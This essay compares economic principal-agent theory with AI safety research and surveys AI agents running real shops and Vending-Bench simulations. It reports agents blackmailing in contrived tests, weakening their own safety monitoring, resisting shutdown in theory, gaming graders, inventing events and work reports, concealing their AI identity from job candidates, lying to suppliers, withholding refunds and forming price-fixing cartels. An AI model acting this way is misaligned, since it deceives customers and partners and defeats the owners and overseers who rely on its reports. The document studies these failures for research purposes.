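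A developer can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants, because the agent would then be of little use to the owner. Uncertainty reduces the agent's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, as it does when it runs a business. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this tradeoff between uncertainty and usefulness.

The argument also depends on the owner being the agent's only source of information about her wishes. If the agent could learn them elsewhere, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide. The game assumes that asking the owner has no drawback, but a real owner delegates partly to avoid being asked.

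Most importantly, the agent must treat the owner's decision about whether to switch it off as evidence about its goal. An agent with the fixed goal of maximizing its bank balance learns nothing about that goal when she tries to switch it off, so it treats her action as just an interruption, like a power cut. The game describes how a safe agent could reason, but not whether training would produce such an agent.

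### Why money and computing power help with almost any goal

An agent with a fixed goal can resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation helps with most goals, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same argument applies to resources such as cash and computing power. An agent trying to fill the shelves, win better reviews or raise revenue could use more cash, and with more computing power it could compare more plans or run more copies of itself. An agent that pursued any of these goals hard enough would try to get both.

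An agent may also hoard resources because its designer rewarded it for having them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give slight credit for a useful step as well as for the final goal. In its example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state that earns little. The agent averages more by staying at the useful step, where it earns M/20 on average, than by pursuing the goal. Similarly, a shop agent that gets credit for cash in hand might delay buying needed stock.

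Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to real systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that some people see no reason for an AI to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to protect itself. The instrumental argument shows that an agent can have such a reason without that programming, but only if it already plans towards a fixed goal. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning pushes models in that direction. Because it rewards outcomes, it favours reasoning that is good at achieving them, and such reasoning tends to lead to gathering resources.

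*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* provides some evidence against a strong version of this claim. Researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large set of coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Both models learned to cheat reliably, and they also cheated in a separate test involving the chess program Stockfish. But they sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, and they generally didn't try very hard to exploit their surroundings, as an agent intent on gathering resources probably would have.

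### Agents inside simulated companies

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study tested the prediction in a business setting. It let AI models act autonomously inside a simulated company, then put obstacles in the way of their goals. In the blackmail scenario, a model could try to prevent an impending event.

The survey study *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of an Anthropic announcement about tests of AI models. Models from every major provider in the tests did some harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

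The instrumental argument predicts this blackmail, which removed an obstacle to the model's goal. But the experimenters designed the situation to make harm useful, so the results don't show how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary shop. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls the scenario "highly contrived".

Engels and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, also found a different cause for the blackmail in Google's model Gemini. Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to imitate examples, which often come from another model called the teacher. Gemini's tendency to blackmail came largely from its teacher. Using a different teacher's answers to a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. The effect of changing the teacher suggests that blackmail does not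 follow only from having a goal and an obstacle.

Outside experiments, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the safety monitoring that covered them.

### Do models work for the grader?

A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, distinguished these goals by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more closely both copies followed the grader's stated preferences, the stronger the model's reward-seeking. The documents never showed AI models acting on these preferences,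 so the copies had no examples to imitate.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and retrained each version 36 times to cover every combination of preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

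They then tested an agent's honesty when it conflicted with finishing a task. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
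| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the lying. The gap was similar in a test where the agent could falsify reports to a regulator.

Training models to cheat made them more sensitive to the grader. On one coding-style choice, the grader's average effect on gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training, while its effect on Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15.

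In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji tried to repeat the main finding on another model, Olmo 3, which is open and has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such effect. This kind of training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and an owner would normally buy a model that has had safety training. But they count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking shop agent might behave well wherever it expected an audit, so the owner could learn little from its good record about the rest of its work. The owner could not rely on the agent's written reasoning either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of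 sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Why a trait spreads during training

Whether reinforcement learning makes a habit more common depends on how often the model already shows it and how well it pays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses this for a widely used training method as

Δθ = κη·π·Ā

The left-hand side is the weight that the habit gains in one round of training, on a logarithmic scale. π is the share of the model's attempts in which the habit appears, Ā is how far those attempts score above average, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A habit that appears in 10 per cent of attempts gains ten times as much weight per round as one that appears in 1 per cent and scores equally far above average. This helps to reconcile the findings on Gemini and o3, because a teacher model can pass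 on a habit and reinforcement learning can then make it far more common if it raises the score.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Variety in training may be one such pressure, because working out what the grader will reward helps in every task, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only in that test. *Physics of RL* argues from a simplified model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety it can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. If so, a developer who trains one agent to handle purchasing, sales, hiring and bookkeeping may be more likely to get a reward-seeker than one who trains a narrow pricing tool.

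Training could also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several that would earn similar scores, such as caring about the return on each action instead of the reward for a whole episode. A developer cannot tell from a high score which motive a model has.

### Where the economic and safety models differ

In both kinds of model, an agent neglects whatever its principal fails to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves link their model to incomplete contracts. User well-being falls in their website example for much the same reason that the shopkeeper in the multitask model stops caring for customers. The models differ on what an owner can do about this neglect.

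In the multitask model, a smaller sales bonus does less harm because the shopkeeper dislikes effort and weighs the bonus against it. An agent rewarded only for revenue has nothing to weigh against that reward, so if the owner halves it, the plan with the highest revenue still scores best and the agent behaves as before. To protect customers, the owner has to include their interests in the objective or limit what the agent may do to them.

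The two models also differ in how an agent's skill affects the owner. In Holmström's basic model, a buyer who finds the work easier is worth more to the owner. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a faster agent reaches the point of greatest benefit sooner but also starts doing damage sooner, so its extra speed helps only if the owner can stop it in time.

Economists and safety researchers disagree most sharply over ownership. Economists would sell the firm to an agent that doesn't mind risk, because the agent would then bear all the losses from its own mistakes. If the instrumental argument is right, selling the firm is the worst thing to do when the agent's goal is slightly wrong, because the agent would have the firm's money and no owner to correct it. The threat of dismissal, which keeps an employee honest, would give such an agent a reason to hide its mistakes.

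The late version of o3 behaved much like the economists' agent, since it became honest when it believed honesty would benefit it. Gemini's blackmail looks more like the behavior of the safety researchers' agent, but it came largely from imitating another model. Neither the economic models nor the off-switch game accounts for imitation.

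## What happened when agents ran real shops and start-ups

The agents that have run real shops often neglected the profit they were told to make, a simpler failure than those the economic and safety models predict. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, helped set up most of these businesses.

### An office fridge and a newsroom cabinet

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month in early 2025. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

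Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser and software that showed what each item had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so it needed a person for each purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, but it still couldn't reliably make money on its most popular items.

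Anthropic then lent both versions to a newsroom for three weeks. According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the first version began with $1,000 and needed a person's approval for every purchase. It bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. (The headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.) The second version could place orders of up to $80 on its own, with Seymour Cash supervising. It eventually gave everything away too, and Andon Labs shut it down.

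### A shop with a lease and employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to turn a profit. Luna found painters, chose the stock, set the prices, and interviewed and hired the staff.

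KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to be profitable within three months, though the founders thought that unlikely. By late April the shop had lost $13,000. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that about $62,000 of the original money remained. In roughly four months the shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, less than the $26,000 it spent on AI computing.

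The real loss is probably bigger than the missing $38,000. Luna's clerks earn $22 or $24 an hour, and Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two people full-time. The table gives a rough estimate for four months, using the lower wage.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent | $30,000 |
| Two full-time clerks | about $30,000 |
| AI computing | $26,000 |
| Minus sales | −$25,000 |
| Loss before paying for any stock | about $61,000 |

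If these figures are right, Andon Labs must be paying some of the shop's costs from outside Luna's account.

The shop was still open when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* came out on 2 December 2026. Luna had moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. An iPad on the counter showed $26,247.21 without explanation. If that is the bank balance, the shop has spent more than half of what it had in September. If it is total sales, the shop has sold very little since then.

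### Andon Labs' other businesses and HurumoAI

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona, which Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* listed among the company's experiments in August 2026. The company had vending machines before the café, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven, with more than $14,000 in total sales, which the report noted was not profit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the company opened a waiting list in September 2026 for Pion, the software behind its businesses, so that other people can have an agent run a company.

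In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a software start-up where all his colleagues were AI agents, each with a name, an email address and a file of memories. He wrote about it in Wired that November. Within a few months the company had a working app online that browses the internet for people who want to procrastinate.

### Customers who talked the agent into giveaways

Claudius gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to please. In the multitask model of the shopkeeper, this would mean putting so much weight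 on customer care that sales suffered.

Seymour Cash was supposed to correct this. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of the item. It turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic blames this partly on the two agents sharing a model and therefore its blind spots.

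In the newsroom trial, one reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade the first version of the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced two hours of free snacks. When another reporter cited an invented company rule, the agent cut every price to zero.

The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, was harder to fool. It resisted until the first reporter returned with forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's authority. Claudius warned that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour Cash asked for a board member to confirm them. But after the two agents discussed it further, they accepted the minutes and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversation might have filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so that it lost track of its instructions.

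Giveaways in Anthropic's office became rarer, but the cause is uncertain because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the staff had grown tired of haggling.

### Purchasing and scheduling errors

In the first phase, Claudius often quoted a price before finding out what an item cost. It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

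Anthropic told Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering any request for a new product. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic counts this simple procedure among its most effective changes.

Later agents made mistakes that a price check would not catch. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. In April it got the staff schedule so wrong that the shop closed for three days. Willison (2026) reported in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could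 see them.

Mona made its mistakes because it didn't know the room it was buying for. Luna has cameras, but it repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the shop floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to pick it up.

Some of the agents' errors risked breaking the law. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price. American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius also offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases another employee noticed and the agents backed down.

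Luna has done better with local artists and traders, whose goods now include tea and ceramics. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, some of this stock is on consignment, so the shop pays the maker only after a sale. This arrangement suits Luna, which is bad at guessing what people will buy.

### False reports of work and events

For a time Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the TV cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended only after Claudius noticed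 that the date was 1 April and made up a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had explained that it was all a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. In the newsroom, Claudius told a reporter that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she went to look for it.

Ratliff had the same problem, but in a form more serious for an owner. His agents reported user tests and development work that had never happened. These false claims went into their memory files, and the agents later treated them as facts. An owner who judges the work by such reports can't tell whether it was done, and asking the same agent again won't help, because it will check the same file.

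None of these inventions seems to have been an attempt to gain anything. Anthropic's second report describes no repeat of the blazer episode, but it gives no count of smaller inventions, so it is hard to tell how much newer models have improved.

### Luna as an employer

Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. This is the closest any of the agents came to deceiving people to benefit the business.

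Luna was mostly lenient with the people it hired. One clerk was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the clerk was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the clerk go, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August 2026. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

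Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. This protected them from the worst an agent could do, but it also means we can learn little from the case about how Luna would treat people who depended on it alone. The shop's lead clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He also said that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. The staff put on price tags even though Luna didn't want them.

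### Procedures that limit the damage

A spending limit caps the loss from one bad order. The $80 limit in the newsroom would have blocked a second PlayStation, but it did not stop the giveaways because it applied to purchases, not prices. Seymour Cash set a rule for prices, forbidding any profit margin below 50 per cent, but the rule was just a message to Claudius, and either agent could be argued out of it. If the checkout software blocked sales below cost, customers could not get around the limit by persuading the agent.

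Limits also help control the agents' own running costs. After Ratliff joked about a company outing, his agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up $30 of prepaid credit. He later held meetings in software that capped how many times each agent could speak.

Required checks before a sale work in a similar way. Claudius could research the price, send a payment link and collect the money before ordering anything, so the shop was no longer left with an unsold tungsten cube when a customer changed their mind.

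The usual proposal for acts that are hard to undo, such as dismissing someone or signing a lease, is to require a person's approval first. How well this works depends on who approves. In the first version of the newsroom experiment, the reporter writing about it approved the purchases and had little reason to protect the machine's profits. Andon Labs's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from having humans in the loop "a mirage". Yet at Andon Market, the company's people had to start the dismissal process as well as approve the result.

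Records help an agent only if something makes it read them. Luna's attendance policy sat in its memory for months, and a weekly reminder to compare the policy with the time sheets might have been enough to make Luna use it. Records also let outsiders see who decided what. The conversation logs showed that Andon Labs had prompted the dismissal, a fact many headlines left out.

Checking an agent's decision is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a person paid $24 an hour needs two minutes to review a decision, which costs 80 cents, and one decision in a hundred is a complete loss. Reviewing a $500 order is well worth it because it saves $5 on average, but reviewing a $3 drink order saves only 3 cents on average, which is less than the review costs.

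*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, applies this logic to agents in general. It ties oversight to how much harm a failure would do, as Marx and colleagues do, but also to how easily someone can verify the work and whether anyone can reverse it. Drafting an email needs less control than sending one. For short, routine and harmless tasks, supervision can cost more than the task is worth, and the owner should let the agent work unsupervised.

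Sorting decisions this way is hard because small decisions can add up to a large one. Each free snack in the newsroom cost a few dollars, too little to justify a review. An owner therefore also needs a limit on the total, such as an automatic stop when a week's giveaways pass $50.

### What small experiments cannot show about ordinary firms

Unlike most people who buy snacks, Anthropic's staff and the reporters were trying to break the system. But they were doing it for fun, while a professional fraudster would keep going for as long as it made money.

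The owners were unusual too. The founders told the New York Times that they had left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, a choice that probably reduced sales. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as partly a social experiment, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except marketing for Andon Labs. An owner who wanted only profit might have closed it by summer. But press coverage brought in visitors that an ordinary gift shop would not have had, so even its modest sales may overstate how well Luna ran it.

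Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, so the trials don't show whether a person would have done better. A person would fairly clearly have done better with the first vending machine, since almost any shopkeeper would have accepted an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of drinks. The second phase is harder to judge, because the machines had mostly stopped losing money and even an excellent manager could do little more with an office fridge. At Andon Market, even a good manager would have struggled to pay $7,500 a month in rent by selling candles and board games. But Luna had chosen to sell the candles, and the lead clerk thought a human would have obtained the permit for the shop's sign and awning long before. Luna's computing cost $26,000 over four months, which at that rate is $78,000 a year, enough to pay a human manager.

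A handful of shops is also too small a sample to reveal rare disasters. If an agent ruined one shop in a hundred each year, the chance of it happening to any of five shops in a year would be only about 5 per cent. Most published results also come from models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Luna's record on Fable 5.2 is still short.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns the agents' motives. Except when Luna hid from job candidates that it was an AI, the agents mostly erred by being too generous, and their owners bore the losses. This is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it cared more about profit than about pleasing the person it is talking to.

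## When agents lie for profit

Newer models running simulated shops have been less generous than the agents running real ones, and have made money by cheating. They have lied to suppliers, promised refunds they never paid and fixed prices with rivals. Most of this evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a series of simulations by Andon Labs.

### When a lie pays

Random checks deter misconduct when p·P exceeds G, so a lie pays when

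G > p·P

As before, p is the chance of detection and P is the penalty, including the forfeited gain G. Suppose an agent pays $1.35 for a can of soda but tells a new supplier that it pays $1.00. If the new supplier matches the false price, the agent saves $105 on 300 cans. Suppose also that one supplier in ten detects the lie and refuses to deal, and that the agent then loses another $50 in sales while it looks for a different supplier. The expected penalty, pP, is a tenth of $155, or $15.50. This is much less than the $105 gain, so the agent can expect to profit from lying.

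The agent pursues the $105 because its owner told it to maximise profit. Suppliers are unlikely to detect the lie because they can't see each other's invoices. The owner could read the emails, but she has less reason to than the grocer in the coffee example, because the agent is cheating someone else and she benefits.

Many people won't lie even when they could get away with it. Adding a term c for this aversion to lying changes the condition for lying to G > p·P + c. In a person, c might represent conscience, while in an AI agent it represents whatever aversion the developer's training has produced. When several models get the same instructions and deal with the same suppliers, differences in their honesty suggest differences in c, although their estimates of the chance of being caught may also differ.

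### A simulated year with a vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published the original *Vending-Bench* in February 2025 to test whether a model could keep a simple vending machine business going for months, not mainly to study dishonesty. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who tried the task. But in one run it treated the business as closed and tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

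Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the benchmark, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

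In the simulation, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, good suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent's instructions make its bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of success. According to Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, they also tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. This scoring discourages patience, because a refund that keeps a customer loyal is worth at most what that customer spends before the year ends.

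In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and cooperate, but each has its own score.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,017 in its solo runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models.

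The website Claude World gives several examples. Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company. In fact, it had been buying from competitors, and it ordered from that supplier only once more. It also promised a customer a refund and never sent it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes because this had saved hundreds of dollars, a small part of its final balance.

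In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. As Futurism reported, the price of water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 also sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented quotes as well and refused all of the hundreds of refund requests it received.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices but showed none of the other deception the researchers had seen in recent Claude models. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It often threatened a price war against agents that broke a deal.

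When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it considered collusion wrong. In the inequality, p·P represents the first motive and c the second. Owners can rely less on fear of punishment, because it weakens whenever the agent thinks nobody is checking.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist. It also planned to become a rival's wholesaler so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

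Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the number of emails doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share in which Fable 5 tried to coordinate was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

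Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The news site NeuronFeed described another case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

However, Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm.

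### Truces made and broken

In July 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, describes the setup. The agents wrote to each other under human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which model was using which name. They could report problems to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act, but never took action.

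All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out within days at a profit. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Undercutting by a cent was enough because customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest drink. Suppose they buy 90 bottles a day. If the three sellers share these sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every sale makes $57.60. Sol gained because it had first persuaded its rivals to keep their prices up.

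Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because the move was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3 over the whole test, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. Without being told to, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that called for them.

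These broken agreements show how an agent might treat a business partner that relies on its promises. They are a poor measure of harm to customers, because customers pay less when a cartel collapses.

In Anthropic's own tests, published a few days before these results, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception of the company's recent models. The two findings seem to conflict, but a model can be honest in most situations, including standard audits like Anthropic's, and still lie when it can make money by lying, as in Andon Labs' contest.

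### The models of autumn 2026

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) explains how the company distinguishes lies from mistakes. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

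The soda prices at the start of this section come from one of these runs. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the competitor matched it. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

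However, Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. A single number c is therefore too simple, because a model can have a strong aversion to one kind of misconduct and hardly any to another. An owner who tests only for cartels would miss the false quotes.

GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice, Grok kept quiet and wrote this into its notes as a policy. An agent with a rule like that can repeat the misconduct for months without deciding on it again.

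Claude Fable 5.2, tested in November, recognised that it was in a simulation and remembered reading how the simulation's designers modelled demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of Andon Labs' findings. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of this result.

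### Whether the liars won

The table shows the average balance after a solo year for models whose dealings with suppliers Andon Labs has described.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No, but it broke agreements with rivals |
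| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

Models could do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score until Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it with $16,484. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 paid every refund and still beat Opus 4.7, although it earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone.

Individual lies could still be profitable. The false soda price saved Opus 5.5 about a quarter of the cost of each can. The table can't show how much lying is worth overall, because the models also differ in skill. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same model many times with and without a ban on lying.

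Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and performed worse, but this is only weak evidence that lying raises profits. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine nearly empty and charged too much for Coke, none of which follows from being honest. However, Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the quotes it invented may have helped.

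An owner who picks a model by its profits alone will sometimes get a dishonest one, and can't tell from the final balance whether the model is honest.

### How far to trust the simulations

Many of the models realised they were in a simulation. Lying to an imaginary supplier could then be like bluffing at poker, where everyone expects bluffs and nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 reasoned this way when it considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

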